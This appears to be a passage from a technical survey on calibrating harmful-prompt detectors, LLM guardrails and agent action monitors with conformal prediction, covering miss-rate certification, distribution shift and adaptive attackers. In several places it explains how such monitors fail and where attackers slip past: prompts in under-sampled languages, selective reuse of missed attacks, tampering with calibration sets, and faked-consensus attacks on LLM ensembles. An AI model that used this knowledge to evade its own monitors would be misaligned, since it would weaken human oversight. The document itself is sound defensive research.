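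3. Count its misses among the m attacks, and compute the binomial probability of that many or fewer if the miss rate were exactly β.
4. Certify the candidate if this probability is at most δ/N.
5. From the certified candidates, deploy the one that flags the fewest benign prompts.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified candidate has a miss rate of at most β. The operator can therefore choose any of them, even after looking at their results. If the procedure certifies none, the operator has to collect more attacks, improve the detector or relax the target.

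If the operator can order the candidate thresholds in advance from most to least cautious, the Bonferroni correction is unnecessary. The operator tests each in turn at the full δ and stops at the first failure. A false certification can then occur only if the first candidate that violates the target passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) selects thresholds this way.

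### Certified instructions for a guardrail

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies Learn-then-Test to detectors that give no score. Each detector is a general-purpose language model that reads an input and answers BLOCK or ALLOW, following written instructions called a system prompt. There is no threshold to adjust, so the method searches for better instructions.

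Their simpler method draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs an automatic prompt optimiser on each to produce 20 candidate instructions. It then tests the candidates on separate attacks, using a Clopper-Pearson bound with a Bonferroni correction, and keeps the certified one that lets the most benign inputs through. The overall confidence level is 90%, so each candidate has to pass at a significance level of δ/N = 0.1/20, or 0.5%.

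The second method, CRISP, keeps rewriting the instructions in response to the certification results. Ordinary Learn-then-Test doesn't allow this, because the rewriting could gradually fit the instructions to the certification attacks. CRISP therefore limits how much information about those attacks is used in the rewriting. It first computes a bound on the miss rate from the training attacks and rejects the candidate if that bound is too high. Otherwise it tests the candidate on the certification attacks and reports only that it passed, or a rounded miss rate if it didn't. Each test on the certification attacks uses up part of the permitted error probability.

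| Dataset | What the guardrail should block | Attacks for certification | Benign examples for certification | Attacks for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in outside text | 903 | 897 | 294 |
| Deepset | Direct injections and jailbreaks | 149 | 248 | 55 |
| SPL | Replies that leak a confidential system prompt | 140 | 138 | 52 |
| SID | Replies that disclose private information | 889 | 909 | 306 |

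The smaller the certification set, the further below the target a candidate's miss rate must be. To certify a 10% miss rate with the simpler method, a candidate may miss at most 67 of BIPIA's 903 attacks (7.4%), or 5 of Deepset's 149 (3.4%). With 50 attacks, the number of harmful prompts kNNGuard stores, a candidate that missed none would still fall just short of certification at 10%.

The next table gives the results on the two prompt-injection datasets. Each cell shows the miss rate on the test attacks, then the share of benign inputs that passed.

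| Model | Miss target | BIPIA, simpler method | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, simpler method | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% | none certified | 2%, 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% | 5%, 97% | 13%, 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% | 16%, 96% | 11%, 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | none certified | 1%, 78% | none certified | 4%, 94% |
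| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | none certified | 14%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 5%, 99% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% | 15%, 100% | 9%, 100% |

Every certified guardrail met its target on the test attacks, whereas the original, unoptimised instructions missed 29% to 60% of them. For the two tasks that screen replies, Jawad and colleagues report results only for a 30% target. On leaked system prompts, the simpler method missed 21% of attacks and passed 78% of benign replies, while CRISP missed 8% and passed 60%. On private information, the simpler method missed 15% and passed 97%, while CRISP missed 22% and passed 96%.

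GPT-5.4 mini's 4% miss rate on Deepset is weak evidence because it comes from two misses in 55 attacks, which rules out only miss rates above 11% at 95% confidence. Jawad and colleagues therefore repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA with GPT-4o mini. At a 20% target, CRISP certified a guardrail on 49 splits, and all 49 met the target in testing. At a 30% target, all 50 did. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the targets, so CRISP probably blocked more benign inputs than necessary.

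The targets are loose, since a 10% miss rate lets through one attack in ten. Certifying a 1% miss rate with 20 candidates at the same confidence would require at least 528 attacks, with none missed.

### A share of attacks or a share of traffic?

A bound on harmful prompts that pass is of little use unless the operator knows its denominator. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 500 (0.5%) are harmful.

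| What the detector does | Share of harmful prompts that pass | Share of all traffic that is harmful and passes | Share of passed prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Blocks half of all prompts at random | 50% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Misses 20% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of benign ones | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first column is the miss rate. A detector that blocks nothing meets a 1% bound on either of the rates in the other two columns, and conformal risk control could select such a detector. If 999 calibration prompts from this traffic include five harmful ones, a threshold that lets everything through gives (5 + 1)/1,000, or 0.6%, which is below the 1% bound.

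An operator could limit the miss rate to 5% by capping missed attacks as a share of all prompts. If 0.5% of prompts are harmful, the cap would have to be 5% of 0.5%, or 0.025%. This requires at least 3,999 calibration prompts, about 20 of them harmful, so it takes about as many attacks as calibrating on 19 attacks directly. The operator must also know how common harmful prompts are.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) controls the overall share in a system that supervises AI agents operating phone apps. One model scores the risk of each tap or keystroke that the agent proposes, and the agent carries out the action if the score is below a threshold. A second model chooses how to handle the other actions, for example by asking the user to confirm them. The loss is 1 if the agent executes a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and it is averaged over all proposed actions, including harmless and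 rejected ones.

Feng and colleagues write that a 1% target ensures that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". Their formula doesn't guarantee this. If the agent executes only half of the proposed actions, harmful actions can make up 1% of all proposals but 2% of executed actions.

Their results also show that the overall share depends on the mix of tasks. On 150 harmful tasks, 4.37% of all steps were harmful and executed. When Feng and colleagues added 150 benign tasks and gave both groups equal weight, the figure fell to 2.19%, although the controller hadn't changed. The figures for the agents without CORA also halved.

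A bound on the threshold may not cover the whole system either. With a 5% target, harmful actions that passed CORA's calibrated threshold made up 2.42% of 1,075 held-out actions. In another experiment, which compared versions of the second model, they made up 5.67% at the same threshold. Feng and colleagues don't explain the difference. The agent also executed more actions in that experiment, 93.3% instead of 90.0%, so the second model may have released some that the threshold had held back.

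### Groups too small to certify

An overall bound can also hold while the detector fails completely on one small group. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues study this problem for AI agents that call software tools in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026). When an agent sends an email, text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body, but it shouldn't determine the recipient. They therefore sort the fields of each tool call into roles, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command and content. They count a field as a violation if untrusted text changed it against the user's wishes and the detector let it through.

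On the InjecAgent benchmark, violations occurred in 2.9% of all fields, well within the single 10% bound across them. Yet the detector let through every attacked target field. About 12% of fields in the combined data were targets, so a 1% bound across all fields would allow violations in about 8% of targets if no other fields had violations.

Rahman and colleagues therefore use conformal risk control to calibrate a separate threshold for each role. If a role has too few calibration fields for its target risk level, the algorithm moves it into a pool of high-risk roles and computes one threshold for the pool. Credentials had to be pooled because each calibration set contained at most 22 of them and some contained none. Pooling them with targets and commands gave enough fields for a 1% bound.

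But the bound then applies only to the pool. If credentials make up 2% of the pool, a 1% bound allows violations in half of all credentials. No credential violations occurred in the tests, and Rahman and colleagues describe credentials as controlled in practice but not certified. The data from all six models combined contained only about 91 credential fields. By the zero-miss formula, finding no violations in 91 fields supports an upper limit of about 3% on the violation rate at 95% confidence.

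Pooling would work the same way for attack families. An operator with four attacks from each of five families can't certify a 5% miss rate for any one family, but can for the pool of 20. If the families are equally common, one of them could still have a 25% miss rate under that bound.

These violation rates also count fields that no one attacked. About 85% to 94% of the target fields in the benchmarks were under attack, so including the rest made little difference. In a service where attackers reach only 1% of fields, a 1% bound would hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues point out that calibrating on attacked fields alone removes this dependence on the share of fields attacked.

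Separate thresholds made the agents less useful. Without a defence, the agents completed 35.1% of their tasks. With separate thresholds, they completed 9.9% if the system rejected flagged calls, and 25.2% if it restored flagged fields to trusted values. The system intervened in 30.6% of benign fields.

### How many false alarms does a low miss rate cost?

In the simulated population of Tong and colleagues, where harmful scores average two standard deviations above benign ones, a 10% miss rate means flagging 24% of benign prompts, a 5% miss rate 36%, and a 1% miss rate 63%. An operator certifying a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence with 59 attacks has to use the lowest attack score as the threshold. On average, that threshold misses 1.7% of attacks and flags about 61% of benign prompts.

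Having too few attacks causes false alarms even if the detector ranks every attack above every benign prompt. An appendix to *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances* derives a lower bound for rules that use only the new prompt's rank among the m known attacks. A new attack is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. If the rule lets prompts at some rank through with probability g, this alone contributes g/(m + 1) to the miss rate, so g can be at most β(m + 1). Since this limit applies at every rank, no benign prompt passes with a higher probability:

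false-positive rate ≥ 1 − β(m + 1)

With ten known attacks and a 5% miss target, the detector must flag at least 45% of benign prompts. A perfect detector can achieve this minimum by flagging every prompt that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring known attack, and a random 45% of the rest. With a 1% target, the minimum is 89%. The minimum falls to zero at 19 attacks for a 5% target and at 99 for a 1% target. From there on, the overlap between benign and harmful scores determines the false-positive rate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that any rule with a distribution-free guarantee should depend only on ranks.

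Their experiments show how much the overlap matters. On a set of recorded drives with 50 to 70 dangerous examples, the warning system met its target miss rates with a false-alarm rate well below 1%. For a robot that predicts whether its grip on an object will fail, the false-alarm rate was 11% at a 5% miss rate and 4% at a 10% miss rate. Published tests of harmful-prompt detectors suggest a much larger overlap, since many detectors miss most attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

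Luo, Zhao and colleagues also point out that a marginal guarantee suits some users better than others. A driver rarely faces more than one collision, so the average miss rate is a reasonable guide, but a company with a large fleet has to worry that many warnings might fail together. The operator of a harmful-prompt detector is in a position more like the company's, because attackers can share a prompt that evades the detector.

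Kotte proves a different limit, on the share of released outputs that are wrong. Applied to prompts, let μ be the share of all traffic that is harmful, α′ the highest acceptable share among prompts that pass, and p the share of traffic that passes. Harmful prompts that pass make up at most α′p of all traffic, and those that the detector blocks make up at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ α′p + (1 − p), which gives

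share of traffic blocked ≥ (μ − α′) / (1 − α′)

If 5% of traffic is harmful and at most 1% of passed prompts may be harmful, the detector has to block at least 4% of all traffic. It can block that little only if every prompt it blocks is harmful. If 0.5% of traffic is harmful, the same target requires no blocking, as in the table above. For most prompt detectors, this minimum is therefore easy to meet, and the quality of the score matters more.

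The limit is more severe in Kotte's tests, which concern wrong answers instead of harmful prompts. On a set of factual questions where models erred 80% of the time, they would have to withhold at least 78% of answers to meet a 10% error target. Of 716 combinations of model, task, score and target, all with targets of at most 20%, a method based on Hoeffding's inequality certified 51, and the best method certified 80.

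Kotte also calibrated on one dataset and tested on another in 16 cases, and the error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold during use didn't reduce this number. Kotte proves that a method that learns only whether released answers were right can't guarantee the target under arbitrary changes in the data unless it releases nothing. A monitor that also learned about withheld answers met the target in all 16 cases. For a prompt detector, this would mean labelling blocked prompts as well as those that pass.

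## Can reweighting the calibration prompts repair a change in traffic?

Reweighting can bring the false-positive rate back to its target if the new benign traffic is a different mix of the kinds of prompt already in the calibration set, but not if it includes new kinds. Reweighting also reduces the effective size of an already small calibration set, and the weights are hard to estimate from text.

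### Covariate shift and label shift

In a covariate shift, users send a different mix of prompts, but the chance that any given prompt is harmful stays the same. In a label shift, the share of harmful prompts changes, but the mix of prompts within the harmful and benign groups stays the same.

Label shift doesn't affect a threshold calibrated on benign prompts, because the false-positive rate depends only on benign prompts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* notes more generally that a guarantee for each label separately holds for every mix of labels. The share of flagged prompts that are harmful does change. For a detector that catches 80% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, this share rises from 7.4% to 81% if harmful prompts go from 0.1% to 5% of traffic.

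Guarantees that pool the labels depend on how common each label is. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) corrects them by weighting each calibration example according to how much more or less common its label has become. Under some assumptions, unlabelled new data are enough to estimate these weights.

Covariate shift can change the false-positive rate itself. Suppose again that 90% of benign prompts are in English, and that the detector flags 2% of those and 32% of the benign prompts in other languages, for an overall rate of 5%. If the service expands abroad and the two groups become equally common, the overall rate rises to 17%, even though the detector and the kinds of prompts within each group haven't changed.

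### How the weights work

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by weighting each calibration prompt x by a likelihood ratio w(x), which is its probability in the new benign traffic divided by its probability in the old. In the example, English prompts fall from 90% to 50% of benign traffic, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Prompts in other languages rise from 10% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 5.

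The weighted p-value replaces the count of calibration prompts with their total weight:

p(x) = (w(x) + total weight of the calibration prompts that score at least as high as x) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration prompts)

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. If every weight is 1, p(x) is the ordinary conformal p-value. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not change p(x), so the operator only needs to know the ratios up to a constant. Dividing each weight by the denominator gives normalised weights, which sum to 1.

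The proof follows the one for equal weights. Suppose we know the n calibration prompts and the new benign prompt, but not which of the n + 1 is new. If prompt j is the new one, the joint probability is the new-traffic probability of prompt j times the old-traffic probabilities of the others. This equals w(xⱼ) times the old-traffic probabilities of all n + 1 prompts. Only w(xⱼ) depends on j, so the probability that prompt j is the new one is its normalised weight.

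By the same counting argument as for equal weights, the prompts that the detector would flag if they were the new prompt have a total normalised weight of at most α, so the new prompt is one of them with probability at most α.

### What the operator has to know

The guarantee requires the true ratios. If the mix of languages changes but the prompts within each language stay the same, an operator can compute the ratios from each language's share of traffic before and after the change. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the same approach for any shift with a low-dimensional cause. In one of their examples, a hospital needs only one summary figure about another hospital's patients to compute the weights.

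Reweighting requires that every kind of prompt in the new traffic also had some chance of appearing in the old. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* lists this overlap as a condition of its weighted method. The condition fails when the hospitals bring in questions about drug overdoses, which the service had never seen. The ratio for such a question is infinite and its p-value is 1, so the detector would pass all of these questions, including harmful ones.

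Finally, the labels must keep the same meaning. Operators rarely have labels for new traffic, so they compare all the old prompts with all the new ones. If each prompt's chance of being benign is unchanged, the ratio for all traffic equals the ratio for benign traffic times a constant, which cancels. If the operator rewrites the policy so that a formerly forbidden topic becomes acceptable, the two ratios no longer differ by only a constant, and the calibration set lacks benign examples of that topic.

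Even with exact ratios, the guarantee is still an average over calibration sets. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that its guarantee for a randomised version of the method doesn't extend to any one calibration set or to every input.

### The new prompt's own weight

Suppose the operator has 20 calibration prompts, each with weight 1, and a 5% target. The lowest p-value a new prompt of weight w can get is its weight divided by the total, w/(20 + w). For a weight of 1 this is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the detector can flag the prompt. For a weight of 2 it is 9.1%, which is above the target. If the weight is above about 1.05, the detector cannot flag the prompt, however suspicious it looks.

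A new prompt can be flagged only if the calibration weights add up to at least 19 times its own weight for a 5% target, or 99 times for a 1% target. The weights are likelihood ratios, which average 1 over the old traffic, so their sum is roughly the number of calibration prompts. Flagging a non-English prompt with weight 5 therefore takes about 95 calibration prompts at a 5% target and 495 at 1%.

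With 20 calibration prompts, 18 English and two not, the total weight is 20. The lowest p-value for a non-English prompt is then 5/25, or 20%. The detector meets its target partly by ignoring half of the traffic, and attackers who write in those languages get through. (A later section covers tests of weighted calibration under attack, in intrusion detection.)

*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) examines two ways around this minimum. The first multiplies the new prompt's own weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. This keeps the guarantee but makes the decision partly random. A non-English prompt that outscores all 20 calibration prompts would get a p-value anywhere between 0% and 20%, so the detector would flag it only a quarter of the time. The second fits a smooth curve to the weighted scores and reads the p-value from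 its tail. Hennhöfer and Preisach report that smoothing found anomalies where the standard weighted method found none. However, its error rate is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples, so the guarantee doesn't cover the small calibration sets for which smoothing is most appealing.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights also make the deployed error rate more variable, because a few heavy prompts largely determine the threshold. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

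effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which equals n when all weights are equal. Suppose 180 of 200 calibration prompts are in English and we reweight them to match traffic that is half English. The weights add up to 200 and their squares to about 556, so the effective size is 40,000/556, or about 72. Under the beta distribution, the false-positive rate at a 5% target would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 200 equally weighted prompts. For 20 prompts in the same proportions, the effective size is about 7.

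Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They aimed for prediction intervals with 90% coverage, calibrated on a quarter of the data, and resampled the test set to create a covariate shift. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average. Weighting by the true likelihood ratios raised this to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits because weighting reduced the effective sample size. Unweighted calibration on a subsample of that size, tested without a shift, gave almost the same spread.

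They also estimated the ratios from data by training a classifier to tell calibration examples from new ones. Each example's weight was the classifier's odds, the probability that the example was new divided by the probability that it was a calibration example. Average coverage was 91.0% whether the classifier was logistic regression or a random forest. But the data had only five input variables, and the true shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

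For a detector, the standard formula can overstate the effective size. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the error of a deployed threshold depends on the weights of the cases beyond it. A safe estimate of the effective size is the number of calibration examples divided by the average ratio over the fraction α of new traffic where the ratio is largest. In the language example, half of the new traffic has a ratio of 5, so the effective size of 200 prompts may be only 40, rather than the 72 given by the standard formula. This worst case is plausible because the benign prompts that look most suspicious mostly have large weights.

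The same calculation gives less cause for concern when the change affects only a rare group. In Pournaderi's example, a group grows from 0.05% to 1% of traffic, a ratio of about 21. At a 5% target, the average ratio over the most affected 5% of traffic is only 5.2. A thousand calibration examples are then worth about 190, whereas dividing by the largest ratio would give 48.

Errors in the estimated weights can also raise the error rate. Pournaderi cites a bound by Lei and Candès under which this increase is at most half the weights' average absolute error. If the weights are off by 0.1 on average, the upper limit on the error rate rises from a 5% target to 10%.

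### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried weighted conformal prediction on two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two large ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. An alarm for changes in traffic, described in a later section, is meant to trigger the reweighting.

The calibration set had 300 benign prompts. The new data were 200 harmful prompts of one of three kinds: jailbreaks from public collections, paraphrases of harmful requests, or requests with an optimised suffix. For each prompt, the method returns every label it doesn't rule out, which may be one, both or neither. Coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is among those returned, and the target was 90%.

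To estimate the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression on each classifier's internal embeddings to separate the calibration prompts from the new ones, then limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. Each cell in the table shows coverage on the new data without reweighting, coverage with reweighting, and the effective sample size, in that order.

| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | Public jailbreaks | Paraphrases | Optimised suffixes |
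|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 82.5% → 98.5% (88) | 39.5% → 78.5% (46) | 58.5% → 60.5% (206) |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 79.0% → 81.0% (300) | 36.5% → 37.0% (300) | 90.0% → 90.0% (300) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 54.0% → 56.0% (300) | 17.5% → 19.0% (300) | 63.0% → 73.0% (300) |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69.0% → 76.5% (300) | 19.0% → 19.5% (300) | 47.0% → 53.0% (300) |

Reweighting failed for three of the classifiers, even though their effective sample size was 300 out of 300. The logistic regression separated the calibration prompts from the new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of being new, so all 300 weights were set to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights always give the maximum effective sample size, whatever their value, because the formula measures only how even the weights are.

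Some coverage still improved because of a shortcut in the code, which always gave the new prompt a weight of 1 instead of its own likelihood ratio. Because the calibration weights add up to only 30, this moves the threshold from the 90.3rd percentile of the calibration scores to the 93rd, whatever the new data look like.

Perfect separation can mean that the two kinds of prompt really don't overlap, or that the embeddings have too many dimensions for so few examples. To tell which, Leong split benign prompts at random into groups of 300 and 200, so there was no shift to detect. On Text-Moderation's 768-dimensional embeddings, the logistic regression still classified 94% of its training examples correctly, but did no better than chance on held-out ones. It had memorised the examples, and 30% of the weights fell to their floor value. DeBERTa's embeddings didn't have this problem. Leong did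 not run this check for the two large classifiers, whose embeddings have about 4,000 dimensions.

Compressing the embeddings to the 32 directions of greatest variation repaired the weights for both large classifiers on the public jailbreaks. Leong measured the effect on coverage only for this shift. Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. (The starting figure for Llama Guard differs slightly from the one in the table.) ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and Llama Guard's did with 128.

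Reweighting worked for Llama Guard, but it reduced the effective sample size from 300 to 19.6. With equally uneven weights, a calibration set of 50 prompts would have an effective size of about three.

The coverage figures provide little information about false positives, because all the new prompts were harmful. Coverage on those prompts measures how often the method kept "harmful" as a possible label. All the calibration prompts were benign, so the labels changed along with the inputs, and the shift was not a pure covariate shift. A higher threshold makes the method more likely to keep both labels, so some of the recovery may come from prompts it left undecided. Leong didn't count these. Leong warns that the limits on the weights, the fixed weight for the new prompt and other simplifications remove the formal guarantee. The collapse of the weights is the more solid finding because it doesn't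 depend on these choices.

### Weights chosen in advance

An operator can also avoid estimating ratios. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the user fix the weights before seeing the data, for example by giving recent prompts more weight. The new prompt gets a weight of 1. If the prompts are independent, then

false-positive rate ≤ α + 2 × (weighted average distance between the old and the new scores)

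The distance is the total variation distance between the distribution of benign scores when a calibration prompt arrived and the distribution now. The average uses normalised weights, and the new prompt contributes a distance of zero. Because the distance compares scores instead of whole prompts, a change in topic that doesn't affect the scores doesn't increase it. If nothing has changed, the distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds. With badly estimated likelihood-ratio weights, the guarantee may fail even if nothing has changed.

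Suppose each new calibration prompt reduces the weight of every older one by 1%. If the score distribution drifts by at most 0.01 percentage points per prompt, the false-positive rate exceeds its target by at most two percentage points. After a sudden change, the excess is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of calibration prompts collected since the change. This limit is 37 percentage points after 100 prompts and 4.9 after 300. With 300 new prompts, the operator could instead discard the older ones and calibrate on the new ones alone.

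These weights also rule out a 1% target. The old prompts' weights add up to less than 99 however many the operator keeps, so no p-value can be as low as 1%.

Barber and colleagues tested this weighting with a 90% coverage target. In simulations, sudden changes reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 83.5%, and the weights raised it to 88.4%. Coverage rose from 83.8% to 88.8% under simulated gradual drift, and from 85.2% to 89.0% on Australian electricity data. The weights also widened the intervals in all three cases. The bound is useful only if there is already reason to think the drift is slow, because the distances can't be determined from the data.

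### Calibrating on the classifier's own labels

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, study changes that likelihood ratios can't generally correct, in which inputs of the same class start to look different. An example is a camera whose pictures become noisier. Their method, pseudo-calibration, collects unlabelled new inputs, treats the classifier's predictions as the true labels, and calibrates on those. They prove that

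coverage ≥ 1 − α − (classifier's loss on the old data) − (sensitivity of the classifier × size of the shift)

The loss counts wrong predictions in full and low-confidence correct ones in part. The bound assumes that class proportions stay the same and that the inputs in each class shift only a limited distance. Even without a shift, a loss of 10% raises the error limit from the 5% target to 15%.

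In their image tests, which targeted 80% coverage, pseudo-calibration raised coverage from 37% to 51% on one set of noisy handwritten digits but lowered it from 75% to 42% on mildly distorted pictures from 100 classes. A variant that assigns random labels where the classifier is unsure reached 76% coverage on the digits and 93% on the pictures. On the pictures, however, it listed 15 possible classes on average, when six would have been enough to reach the target.

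The basic method is poorly suited to controlling false alarms. Because a detector labels only low-scoring prompts as benign, the new calibration set would leave out the high-scoring benign prompts that cause false alarms, and the threshold would be too low.

### Which changes can an operator repair?

A change in the mix of known groups is the easiest to repair, and it doesn't require weights. With a separate threshold for each group, the false-positive rate meets its target whatever the mix. In the example, a 5% target takes 38 benign calibration prompts, 19 in English and 19 in other languages. Reweighting needs about 95 before it can flag any non-English prompt. Non-English prompts make up only a tenth of the old traffic, so an operator who can't search for them would have to sample about 190 prompts to find 19.

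If the groups are unknown, a cap on the likelihood ratio may be enough. If no kind of benign prompt becomes more than B times as common, the false-positive rate can grow by at most a factor of B, so the operator can calibrate on the old prompts with a target of α/B. Pournaderi describes this as a cautious baseline from earlier work. The table shows the smallest calibration sets that allow this target when the threshold is the highest benign score.

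| Cap on the ratio (B) | 5% target, on average | 5% target, 95% confidence | 1% target, on average | 1% target, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 19 | 59 | 99 | 299 |
| 2 | 39 | 119 | 199 | 598 |
| 4 | 79 | 239 | 399 | 1,197 |
| 10 | 199 | 598 | 999 | 2,995 |

This method needs no weight for any individual prompt, but it usually flags far fewer prompts than the target allows and so misses more attacks. Another option is to keep each calibration prompt with probability w(x)/B. The remaining prompts are a fair sample of the new benign traffic, so the exact binomial calculation applies to them. With a cap of B = 4, it would take about 236 prompts to leave 59 on average. Because the selection is random, two operators with the same data would get different thresholds. Certifying the weighted threshold itself at 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 1,100 examples under Pournaderi's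 bound that uses only this cap, or 9,600 under a simpler bound.

An operator can't determine the cap from the data, because the largest ratio in a sample may be well below the largest in the traffic. The cap may be enormous for text from different sources. Bista and colleagues could easily identify the source of an email, which suggests that many emails from one source would be very rare in another.

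In such cases the operator needs fresh prompts. Estimating the weights would require them anyway, and if attacks are rare, the operator can use those prompts to set the threshold directly. Reweighting is most useful before the new traffic arrives, when the operator knows how the mix will change but has no new prompts to calibrate on.

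## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who adapts?

No conformal bound on missed attacks holds against someone who can send any prompt and learns which ones get through. A bound can hold if there are limits on what the attacker can change, but such limits are easier to find in images and network traffic than in language. The false-positive rate is safer because it depends only on the threshold and on benign prompts.

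### What can the attacker change?

Many attackers copy published prompts. If the operator calibrates on a random sample of those prompts and attackers pick from them in the same proportions, the next attack is exchangeable with the calibration attacks, and the bound on misses holds. The bound can fail if one attack family becomes more popular, unless each family has its own threshold.

An adaptive attacker changes a prompt in response to the detector. The final prompt therefore depends on the threshold, which was set using the calibration attacks, so it is no longer exchangeable with them. Collecting more calibration attacks doesn't restore exchangeability.

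Other attackers tamper with the calibration set, for example by getting their own prompts into the data that the operator treats as benign.

| What the attacker does | Bound on false positives | Bound on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses published attacks | Holds | Holds if the calibration attacks are a fair sample of those in use |
| Chooses prompts in response to the detector | Holds | Fails |
| Tampers with the benign calibration prompts | Can fail | None to begin with, but misses can rise |
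| Tampers with the calibration attacks | Holds | Can fail |

An adaptive attacker leaves the false-positive bound intact because neither the benign prompts nor the threshold has changed.

### Why an average fails against selection

Suppose a detector misses 5% of known attacks. An attacker who knows which 5% can send only those and get through every time, without rewriting anything. If the attacker can only narrow the choice to a tenth of the known attacks, and that tenth includes all the missed ones, half of the attempts still succeed. In general, an overall miss rate of β allows a miss rate of up to β/δ in a group that makes up a share δ of the attacks.

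*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) measured the effect of selection on a system that combines four language models to answer multiple-choice questions. The system uses a conformal threshold to decide which answers to keep, and the correct answer should be among them 90% of the time. The attacker shows the models a fabricated conversation in which other participants all give the same wrong answer.

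When the attacker did this for the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, because the other 90% of questions were not attacked. When the attacker chose a random 10% instead, coverage on those questions fell by 14.3 points.

The attacker could lower coverage without knowing the correct answers or even the system's confidence. Coverage fell by 37.9 points when the attacker chose the questions for which the system kept the most answers, and by 36.4 points when the attacker had no access to the system and used an unrelated model to choose questions.

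### No guarantee for every single prompt

If the error rate were guaranteed for each prompt separately, an attacker could not raise it by choosing which prompts to send. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can provide such a guarantee for numerical predictions without assumptions about the data. Vovk extended the argument to labels.

Suppose a detector is guaranteed to miss any given harmful prompt at most 5% of the time over random calibration sets, whatever the distribution of prompts and labels. Take a benign prompt so rare that it almost certainly isn't in the calibration set. If that prompt were harmful and nothing else changed, the detector would have to flag it at least 95% of the time. But the calibration data would almost certainly be the same in both cases, so the detector must flag the benign prompt about as often. This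 applies to every rare prompt, so the detector has to flag about 95% of them, harmless or not.

Vovk's theorem covers inputs that each have probability zero, as in continuous data. Text is discrete, so an operator could in principle calibrate on repeated copies of a common message such as "hello". This exception makes little difference for rare prompts. A prompt that makes up a share q of traffic has a probability of at most nq of appearing among n calibration prompts, so the detector must still flag it with a probability of at least 95% − nq. This lower bound is 94.99% for a one-in-a-million prompt and 100 calibration prompts.

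A detector may still work well on individual prompts. The theorems only rule out proving, from the calibration data alone, that it works well on every prompt. Additional assumptions can make such a proof possible. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) rederives the impossibility result from classical statistics, but also points out that textbook prediction intervals for linear regression with normally distributed errors are valid at every input. An attacker has no reason to choose prompts that satisfy a comparable assumption.

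*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a weaker guarantee, which covers every group that makes up at least a share δ of the data. An operator can get this guarantee by lowering the overall target from β to βδ, because the miss rate in such a group is at most 1/δ times the overall rate. The paper proves that no distribution-free method for prediction intervals on continuous data does substantially better. As with the cap on likelihood ratios, the required calibration set grows quickly. Keeping misses to 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of attacks takes 199 calibration attacks, and covering groups of at least 1% takes 1,999. For 95% confidence, the required numbers rise to 598 and 5,990.

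All these figures assume that the attacker selects from the same population of attacks as the operator, so they don't cover new kinds of attack.

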